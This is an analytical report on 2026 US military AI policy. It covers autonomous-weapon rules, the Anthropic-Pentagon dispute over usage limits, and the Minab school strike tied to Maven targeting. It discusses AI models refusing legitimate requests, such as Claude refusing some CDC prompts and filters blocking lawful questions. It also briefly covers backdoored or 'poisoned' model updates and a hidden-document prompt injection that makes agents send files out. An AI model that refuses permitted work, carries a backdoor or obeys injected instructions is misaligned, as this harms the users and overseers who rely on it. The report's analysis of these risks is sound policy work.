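| Limits on an attack | Time | Time and area |
| Explanation | Not mentioned | Relevant staff can audit and explain the technology and data |
| Defences exempt from review | Those protecting crewed bases and vehicles | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles |
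| Semi-autonomous weapon on a drone loses its link | Must not select new targets | No such rule |
| Urgent waiver | Can't cover the legal review | No such exception |

"Sufficient confidence" is weaker than "ensure" but more realistic, since no affordable test can ensure that a weapon will work. The line about explanation would be very hard to meet if officials read it strictly, because nobody can fully explain a large neural network. The change to the waiver matters less than it seems to, because a separate paragraph still requires the military services to review the legality of every such weapon.

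### The update due in September 2026

The memorandum, signed on 5 June 2026, gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. As of early December, the department doesn't appear to have published a new version or said whether one exists. It must notify the defense committees in Congress within 30 days of any change, but it could do so without telling the public. The 2023 text is therefore the best available guide to the rules, but it may no longer be in force.

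Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, objected to the timetable in a letter described in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians. He added that an ally might respond to such an accident by closing its bases or airspace to American forces, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into attacking the wrong people.

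Congress could put rules into law that a defense secretary couldn't rewrite. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defense bill that would do this, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and partly defines it. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The department would have to keep a register of failures and near misses, and could not let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft would also write the senior review into law, while urging the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

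The rules are in a committee's draft, which both chambers can still change, and they don't appear to have been enacted by early December. The same draft proposed a command for robotic and autonomous systems. At the end of November, defence officials were still making plans in case Congress didn't legislate for one.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced his own version, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It is meant to get drones and robots to all the services quickly by bringing buyers, engineers and troops together so that they can "rapidly iterate", in Hegseth's words (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command to start on 1 October 2027. The department plans to choose a commander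 by 7 January (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary could delegate existing powers to the command.

Rapid iteration is a good way to keep up with an enemy who changes tactics every month, but it is hard to reconcile with the directive's rule on retesting. If engineers changed a weapon's software every week and testers repeated a 230-trial test each time, they would need about 12,000 failure-free trials a year. In practice, testers would probably test only what had changed, and they would have to identify those changes correctly.

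Human control also came up when Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Even the agreement Bessent described wouldn't settle much, because a general who only approves a mission could count as involved in everything the weapons then do.

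### A drone that loses its radio link

Suppose a soldier selects one tank on a drone's video feed, and jamming cuts the link after launch. If the drone continues to that tank, it is a semi-autonomous weapon and needs no senior review. If the soldier instead sent it to attack any tank it could find in a valley, it is an autonomous weapon and needs that review. In both cases a person decided to use force, and nobody can correct the drone after the link is lost.

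Horowitz considers a similar case, an air-to-air missile that uses AI to find its target and that nobody can call back. As with today's missiles, a commander has authorised the attack and a pilot has fired, and the only difference is a more capable seeker. That argument is persuasive for a missile that flies for 30 seconds, because the scene will hardly have changed. It is weaker for weapons that search for longer, because the original decision has less to do with what they hit. A drone that searches for 40 minutes may find its tank next to an ambulance that wasn't there at launch.

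Limits on time and area keep that decision relevant. A drone that flies at 30 metres per second for ten minutes can travel 18 kilometres, so it could reach anywhere within about 1,000 square kilometres. If software confines it to a valley two kilometres square, an officer has only four square kilometres to check for civilians beforehand. But the software needs an accurate position to keep the drone inside that area, and an enemy who jams the radio link may also jam satellite navigation.

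A rule that drones must abort whenever they lose contact would be safer for civilians, but it would let an enemy stop any drone by jamming it. That would be a severe weakness in Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The military case for letting a drone finish an attack on a target that a person chose is strong. The case for letting it look for new targets is weaker, and depends on how well it can recognise them and how empty the area is.

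### A ship facing more missiles than its crew can judge

Twelve missiles detected 20 kilometres from a ship and flying at 300 metres per second would arrive in about 67 seconds. A crew that needed ten seconds to judge each missile would have time to judge only six. The Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, has an automatic mode for such attacks, in which it selects and fires at targets faster than people can. The directive classes it as an autonomous weapon but exempts it from senior review because it is defensive and an operator supervises it.

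The operator can stop the gun but can't judge each target. Well before the missiles arrive, though, the crew can judge whether an attack is under way and whether any friendly aircraft or ships are nearby. The gun's task is also fairly easy, since very few harmless objects fly fast and low over the sea towards a warship. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that autonomy is easier to get right on a "cleaner" battlefield, and Horowitz thinks an autonomous tank would be one of the hardest weapons to build and test.

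Horowitz says that crews have used Phalanx safely for decades, which is mostly true. But in 1991 a Phalanx in automatic mode on the frigate Jarrett fired at decoys released by the battleship Missouri and hit the Missouri. Patriot's automatic mode did worse in 2003, when many coalition aircraft were flying. Reliability in automatic mode therefore depends heavily on when people switch it on, so human judgement matters a good deal even though nobody approves the individual shots.

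### An officer with no time to check the list

Suppose targeting software gives an officer a list of 60 targets, three of which are wrong, and 20 minutes to approve it. A proper check takes four minutes, so the officer can check five targets and has to accept the rest. If the officer picks the five at random and catches every error among them, the review will remove on average 0.25 of the three errors (5/60 × 3), or about 8 per cent. Any automation bias would lower that share.

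Formally, this is the most closely controlled of the three cases. A human is in the loop, and because an operator selected every target, the missiles count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review. The directive doesn't cover the software that made the target list unless it counts as part of a weapon. But the officer knows less about most of these targets than a ship's crew knows about the missiles coming at it.

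CSIS wants the directive's definition to include software that selects targets and directs weapons, because the decision to strike is increasingly made in that software. That would close a gap, but it wouldn't cover this case, because CSIS's definition still applies only to systems that act "without further intervention by a human operator", and the officer's click is an intervention. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a related problem in which some weapons that could operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy specify that crews will use them that way. A commander could quickly change that practice without altering the weapon.

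A better rule would give the officer a minimum time per target or limit the length of the list. The directive requires "appropriate" judgement for semi-autonomous weapons as well, so officials could already interpret it as including such a rule, but they don't have to.

### Whether human control adds reliability

Human control can prevent some mistakes because people may have information that the machine lacks. An officer may have heard on the radio that friendly vehicles have just entered the valley, while the drone can't tell that they are friendly. People also make different mistakes from software, so a human check can catch errors that a second copy of the same model would repeat. And a person who can stop a weapon after its first wrong shot may prevent more.

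Sceptics of human control point out that people often make things worse. The crew of the Vincennes misread correct data from their combat system and mistook a climbing airliner for an attacking fighter. Once software is accurate enough, a human reviewer may introduce more errors than they remove. The American government argued in a 2018 paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. On this view, reliability comes from design and testing, and a human is involved so that someone is accountable for the attack. Horowitz leans this way in his account of human judgement, which emphasises an accountable person who authorises force.

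Holding commanders responsible can improve reliability indirectly. A commander who must answer for a strike has a reason to ask how the detector performs in snow, or to limit the drone to a smaller area. But this works only if the commander has those choices and investigators can later learn what went wrong, which is a good argument for the records and the failure register in the Senate draft. An officer who had 20 seconds per target had no such choices. Holding that officer responsible gives the public someone to blame but doesn't make the next target list more reliable.

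The military could measure whether a particular human check works. In an exercise, staff could hide 20 known errors in a list of 400 targets, then count how many errors the officer removes and how many valid targets the officer removes by mistake. For weapons that go through senior review, the directive already requires a demonstration before fielding that operators can exercise appropriate judgement, but it doesn't require this count. It requires no such demonstration when an officer approves targets that software selects for ordinary missiles.

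## Steerability and the dispute over vendors' limits on their models

An officer who approves a target list controls a system from outside. The White House memorandum also requires AI to be steerable, and defines steerability as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it will "pursue a given set of objectives". The definition doesn't specify whose objectives, which matters for commercial language models because the company that trains a model shapes its behaviour before officers use it.

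### How companies and users steer a model

Training has the deepest effect. If raters prefer an answer that refuses a request for a nerve-agent recipe to one that supplies it, the company adjusts the model's weights so that it refuses more often. The change also affects requests the raters never saw. The model may refuse to tell a chemical-defence unit how long the agent stays dangerous on a vehicle, because the question resembles the request for the recipe.

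Written instructions are quicker than retraining. The office that runs the model can put a text such as "You are assisting a chemical-defence unit" before every question, and change it in seconds. The weights stay the same, so training still determines how far the model follows the instructions. A model that obeyed any text would be dangerous, since an enemy could hide commands in a document that the model reads.

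A filter is a separate program that scores each question or answer and blocks those above a threshold. It changes what users get but not the model's internal behaviour, so strictly it falls outside the memorandum's definition. Suppose a filter blocks 90 per cent of dangerous questions about nerve agents and 2 per cent of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 questions from the public are dangerous, it blocks 90 of those and 18 harmless ones. If the defence unit asks 1,000 questions, all of them legitimate, it blocks 20 without preventing any misuse.

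The unit would count those 20 refusals as failures because the system did not perform as required, while the company might count them as correct because the filter worked as its engineers intended. In 2025, Anthropic's commercial Claude model similarly refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that the CDC suspected malice.

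The military used a different version, Claude Gov, with fewer restrictions. Its monitoring software recorded a risk score for each prompt but couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. Anthropic's usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The company had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't directly see how the military used the model. The dispute was therefore mainly about what the department would promise, not about software that blocked its orders.

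### From contract talks to a blacklist

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The department wanted permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

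Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused and called the threats contradictory, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

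On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth wrote that the military "must have full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose, and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over its operational decisions. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Government lawyers later conceded that this ban had no basis in statute.

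The formal designation followed on 3 March. Its basis was a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The dispute combined three separate questions: whether the models were dependable enough, who decides what is lawful and wise, and whether a supplier may change or withdraw a system in use. Someone could agree with Anthropic on the first and with the department on the other two.

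### Whether the models were dependable enough

Amodei wrote that frontier models were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said the department had not accepted an offer to work together on making the models more reliable. His statement gives no error rate or test result, so outsiders can't check the claim. It is plausible, given how often language models changed their advice in simulated crises, but those tests didn't involve weapons, and Amodei was describing the models of February 2026.

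The department didn't really argue the opposite. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement. The department's better argument is that it can judge reliability itself, weapon by weapon, through the tests and reviews in Directive 3000.09. A contract that excluded all such weapons would exclude even a weapon that had passed those tests and reviews.

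A limit based on reliability can also go out of date quickly as AI changes. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports a remark at a May hearing that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today". Such changes also make test results out of date.

Michael warned in his memo that Claude was a "black box" that might contain hidden biases. Any other large model might contain them too, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors. Unpredictability is also a better reason to restrict what a model does than to lift the restrictions.

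More reliable models wouldn't settle the dispute over surveillance. Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a reliability problem. But its main objection was that mass surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, and a model that made no mistakes would make such surveillance more effective.

### Who decides what is lawful and wise

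Parnell said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the military had no interest in it. Amodei disputed the legal point in a statement the same day, saying that the government can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. If that is right, "all lawful uses" permits much of what most people would call mass surveillance, and Parnell's assurance described the department's intentions at the time without limiting them.

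The department objected on principle to a supplier adding its own rules to the law, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote, in a post quoted by MeriTalk, that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". A practical objection is that a crew with a minute to respond to an attack can't wait for a company's permission. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit.

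Anthropic agreed that the department makes military decisions, and said it had never objected to a particular operation. It argued that a supplier can decline to provide a product for a purpose it considers unsafe or wrong, and that a customer who dislikes the terms can buy from someone else. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier. Nobody in the California case disputed that the department could switch suppliers, so the lawsuit was about the penalties the department added.

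Contracts are a poor way to set limits on the military's use of AI, because each one binds a single supplier and lapses when that supplier is replaced. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate essays by Nguyen and Horowitz assessing the White House memorandum. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, argues that Congress should set the limits. That would answer the department's objection to unelected executives setting them, and the limits would apply to every supplier. Until Congress acts, the executive branch decides what "lawful" means, unless someone manages to challenge its interpretation in court.

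### Whether a supplier can change or withdraw a model

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He was troubled that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to press reports in the court record, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

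Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't do what Michael feared, because once a model is running on the department's systems, the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it or see what users type. The government submitted nothing to rebut this. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" the next version of the model before delivering it.

That worry is more serious, because Anthropic trains each new version and the department can't keep an old one forever. But the department and its cloud providers test every version before approving it. By the earlier formula, if a new model refused one in 1,000 legitimate requests, a test of 2,302 varied requests would have about a 90 per cent chance of producing at least one refusal. The same test would probably miss a refusal that occurred only after a rare trigger, as with a backdoor, though any supplier could plant a backdoor,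 including those that accept every term the department proposes.

The government's own conduct makes the fear of sabotage less credible. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that Justice Department lawyers said one of the two designations would not stop contractors from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for national security systems. In April, according to news reports in the court record, the NSA began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. So far, it is the president and his officials who have ordered Claude out of military systems, and they did so while American forces were using it within Maven against Iran.

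### Where the lawsuits stand

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. One of the laws, from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that this law is aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and she set aside the designation made under that law.

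The other law, from 2018, is broader, and challenges to it go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September that court ruled two to one for the department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" a redesign of Claude that would stop it from performing national-security functions, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the majority as saying that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and that the military can't use AI systems "trapped in amber".

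The majority took "manipulate" in the 2018 law to mean simply "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", as CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On that reading, almost any company that trains a model manipulates it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was about deceptive, intentionally subversive acts.

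The different wording of the two laws explains how one designation could fall and the other stand, but not why the courts disagreed about motive. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the penalties, while the appeals court held that the company lost its place because it refused a contract term.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear it. The court doesn't appear to have decided by early December, so the department can still exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for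 it.

### The clause on disabling and modifying systems

Under the June memorandum, agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which forces depend, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, describes this as a requirement for prior approval.

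The clause is demanding because it covers "capability". A contract can forbid a company to switch off a model, but the company can still do so if the model runs on its servers. To remove that capability, the model must run on machines that the government controls, with no connection back to the supplier. According to the evidence in the California case, Claude Gov already came close to meeting this standard.

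Read literally, the clause doesn't ban usage policies, because a promise Anthropic couldn't enforce gave it no power to disable anything. But officials might argue that a contractual limit "prevents use". The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, though agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) takes this to cover AI programmes with "unauthorized corporate provisions". Hegseth's order on "any lawful use" bans such limits far more clearly.

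Security fixes are harder to accommodate. Suppose a supplier discovers that a sentence hidden in a document can make its agents send files to outsiders. It could write a filter within hours or train a new model over several weeks. If officials take ten days to approve the filter, the agents stay exposed or out of use in the meantime, but approving it within an hour would leave no time to check whether it also blocks legitimate work. The memorandum doesn't define "materially". Officials could agree in advance on which kinds of fix may go in at once, provided they can quickly restore the old version.

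A replacement model is a material change. Engineers can't update Claude like ordinary software, so each new version is a different model and needs fresh tests. If the department used a model for 20 kinds of task and ran 230 trials on each, with an expert spending five minutes per trial, testing one new version would take about 383 hours. Three people could do that in a month. Showing 99.9 per cent reliability instead of 99 would take about 24 people working for a month.

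The clause gives officials the right to refuse an update, but they can't use that right sensibly without time to find out what changed. They would have roughly a month. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that the department's January strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release, and that it has not expanded its evaluation staff to match the increase from one supplier to eight on its most secret networks.

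### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. His January order covers every AI contract, so the May agreements with the eight companies should allow any lawful use, but their full texts don't appear to be public. OpenAI announced a deal with the department in February, reportedly with a "safety layer". Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed this as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

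A supplier can sign an "any lawful use" clause and still deliver a model whose training makes it refuse some lawful requests. Accepting the department's terms also doesn't make a supplier's model more reliable. To compare how often suppliers' models refuse, testers would have to give each model the same set of legitimate military requests and count the refusals.

Although their employers have stayed silent, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the California case, 38 people working in AI warned that the penalties would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. This matters for reliability because companies often know their models' weaknesses better than the military does, and a company that expects to be punished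 for mentioning them has a reason to keep quiet. The department could reduce that risk by requiring suppliers to disclose known weaknesses while keeping the decision about use for itself.

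## Targeting at scale in the 2026 Iran campaign and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces used the Maven Smart System, which still included Claude, to help choose targets. That morning a missile strike destroyed a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The military's preliminary inquiry found that American forces were responsible and had mistaken the school for part of a naval base.

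### What Maven and Claude did

While planners prepared for the war, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). It also helped staff assess each strike afterwards. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) adds that the system could read damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

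Accounts of Claude's part differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. A New York Times report, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), states that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the narrower job of scanning and summarising documents. All three could be loose descriptions of the same workflow. If a model summarises forty reports about a site and an officer then moves the site up the list, the model has influenced the choice without suggesting the target.

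Much of the target list was older than either system. The United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades, and a former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the school building hadn't already been on a target list.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also said that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. The final decision is hard to speed up that much if the person making it is expected to check the tools' output.

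### How many targets, and how long for each

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a September Bloomberg report summarized in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the same figure for American and Israeli forces combined, so one of the two is unclear about whose targets it includes. The Post put the American total at 5,500 by 11 March. Klare cites the highest figure, more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, from a White House accounting of 8 April.

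These totals count targets, and one target may take several strikes. Israel's military, for example, reported 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets. The totals also don't show how many targets Maven helped with. The journalist Katrina Manson puts that number at about 10,000, according to the Arab Reform Initiative's *AI and the US-Israel-Iran War*.

If reviewers work around the clock, the average time they have for each target is

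time per target = reviewers × hours / targets

| Reviewers working at once | 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 13,000 targets in 38 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 7 hours |

This gives only a rough bound on the problem, because staff had prepared many of the targets before the war and the number of reviewers isn't public. Israel's military said the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. For example, 4,000 hours would allow four hours per target for 1,000 targets, but only about 18 minutes per target for 13,000.

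The arithmetic for the first day also has little bearing on Minab. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40 in the morning, and the school was in ruins less than two hours later. Its building must have been on the target list before the war started, so the checks that mattered took place in the days and years before.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard navy base. Between 2013 and 2016, according to the Times' analysis of satellite images, a fence went up between it and the rest of the base. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) notes that the base stayed in use less than 100 yards away.

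The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the official database that the military uses to develop targets. Each entry has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it current. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering updates by hand. Its automated replacement is years late. The Times reported that Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the DIA. In February 2026 the agency's coding still labelled the school as a military target.

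In 2019 an analyst noticed that the building had changed and recorded the change in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database, so the note never reached the people choosing targets. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. Senator Tim Kaine complained in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" (Kaine (2026)).

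Old imagery can't fully explain the strike on the school. The Decoder, citing the Times, reports that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. But according to Erfan, a 2018 satellite image already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Either nobody checked the 2019 imagery for signs of a school, or the reported age is wrong.

CNN reported in July that the software for developing targets had produced alerts that the intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, and that senior commanders had bypassed these alerts. Two of its sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war (Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Harici reports that a target could go on a strike list only with a senior officer's approval. No published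 account suggests that any of the alerts mentioned a school.

Several other checks might still have caught the mistake:

- Target vetting, which tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, is optional. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it isn't clear whether anyone asked for vetting.
- Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one under cuts that Hegseth ordered. Bloomberg found that no civilian-harm official had reviewed the Minab site.
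- The Pentagon's "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected places were out of date, and the cuts had stopped one office's work on updating them, a former official there said in the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

Officers at Central Command then turned the DIA's data into coordinates. At least two Tomahawk cruise missiles, or three by some accounts, hit the school and its grounds. Iranian sources give times for the strike ranging from about 10.45 to 11.20. Teachers had been phoning parents to ask them to fetch their children. A Red Crescent doctor quoted by Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian casualties, said that the principal and a teacher moved a group of pupils into the prayer room after the first missile, and that the second missile hit that room too.

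### Who counted the dead

Counts of the dead range from 156 to about 180. In April, the prosecutor of Minab county lowered the official total from 168 to 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the upper limit at 168. A representative of Iran's teachers' unions told TIME (2026) that about 175 people had died, at least 108 of them children.

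Iranian state media have also reported 168 children and 14 adults, which adds up to 182. That version probably mistakes the earlier total for the number of children. The Airwars count is the most useful because anybody can check its names against other records. But its researchers couldn't visit the site, and another passage on the same page gives a minimum of 152.

### Human error or too much trust in software

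The first official explanations did not blame AI. In March, officials told the Times that investigators had considered whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame and thought it unlikely. They suspected a common human error. A week later, Albergotti's sources also blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists.

A close precedent occurred in 1999, long before Maven, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were spread thin.

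Bloomberg's September report, which drew on officials involved in an unreleased internal Pentagon review, also listed outdated intelligence as a cause, along with staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian summary of that report, likewise lists excessive trust in AI. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours of staff time to minutes. Some people at Central Command had reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

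These accounts are easier to reconcile than their headlines suggest. Over-reliance on AI is human behavior, although Erfan's title describes the Pentagon as blaming AI. If staff skipped a check because they thought the software was doing it, the error was human, but they would not have made it without the software. It differs from ordinary automation bias in one respect, since Maven doesn't seem to have produced a wrong answer about the school's age or use, and staff apparently treated the lack of an answer as an answer.

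If, as CNN reported, alerts about old intelligence were already appearing in the target-development software, it is odd that staff were relying on Maven for the same warning. The alerts may never have carried over into Maven, or the people who saw them may not have been the people who used it. Who is to blame depends largely on which is true. In the first case engineers failed to connect two systems, and in the second commanders knew of a problem that their staff did not.

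All of this comes from anonymous officials, some of whom work for organisations that may share the blame. The DIA looks worse if the strike is attributed to an outdated entry, and Central Command if it is attributed to ignored warnings.

### What remains unreleased

A general from outside Central Command, whom the Pentagon has not named, led the investigation and submitted a first version of the report in April. Cooper said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In June Hegseth promised to release the report "when the appropriate time is right". O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had still not published the findings by 26 November. The Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and give details after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul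 in 2021.

The public therefore doesn't know who approved the target, whether anyone vetted it, what Maven displayed about it, or whether Claude processed its file. President Trump has said he doubts a conclusive report is possible.

The military may not have learned much either. DIA analysts normally review all the relevant images and other intelligence after a notable strike. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this review by early July, and that Central Command had given only a handful of officers access to the investigators' interviews while American forces were still attacking Iran. An official answered that the independent investigation was meant to replace the review, and attributed the delay to failures that went back years. That is a fair reason for a long report, but not for withholding the interviews from people who were choosing the next targets.

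Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up such errors.

### Working parts in an unreliable process

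Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the campaign had largely performed their tasks as programmed. This seems to be true of the software used in the Minab strike. The intelligence tool stored the analyst's note, the database returned the entry it held, the alerts appeared, and the missiles probably went where officers had aimed them. Each program might have passed a test against its own specification.

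The process as a whole had a different requirement, which was to strike only buildings that were military targets on the day of the strike. No program was responsible for ensuring this. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 database entries describe buildings that civilians have since taken over, and that every later step handles every entry perfectly. The process will still produce ten strikes on civilian buildings, and if testers use the database as their answer key, each of those later steps will score 100 per cent.

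The earlier calculation for a chain of steps doesn't cover this, because it assumes the job succeeds if every step does its part. At Minab, as with the outdated repair procedure, the missing part was between the steps.

Extra reviewers add little if they all rely on the same record. If the analyst, the lawyer and the commander all take the building's use from one DIA label, none of them will catch an error in that label. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* makes this point about the military lawyers, whose review could not have exposed the mistake if it began from the outdated classification. The article also warns that a tool like Maven could pass on an old label with "a false aura of analytical confidence". A decade-old entry may look as current as one from last week on a well-designed screen.

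The people involved were also at fault. Whichever agency was responsible for the entry failed to update it, and the commanders failed to verify the target. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to confirm that a target isn't civilian, and Just Security argues that verification was feasible for a fixed building whose conversion was visible in commercial satellite images. Still, the process made both failures easy, because an analyst could file a correction where no target developer would see it, and a commander could dismiss a warning without looking at a new image.

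### Whether an automated check would have saved the school

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare every target with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person.

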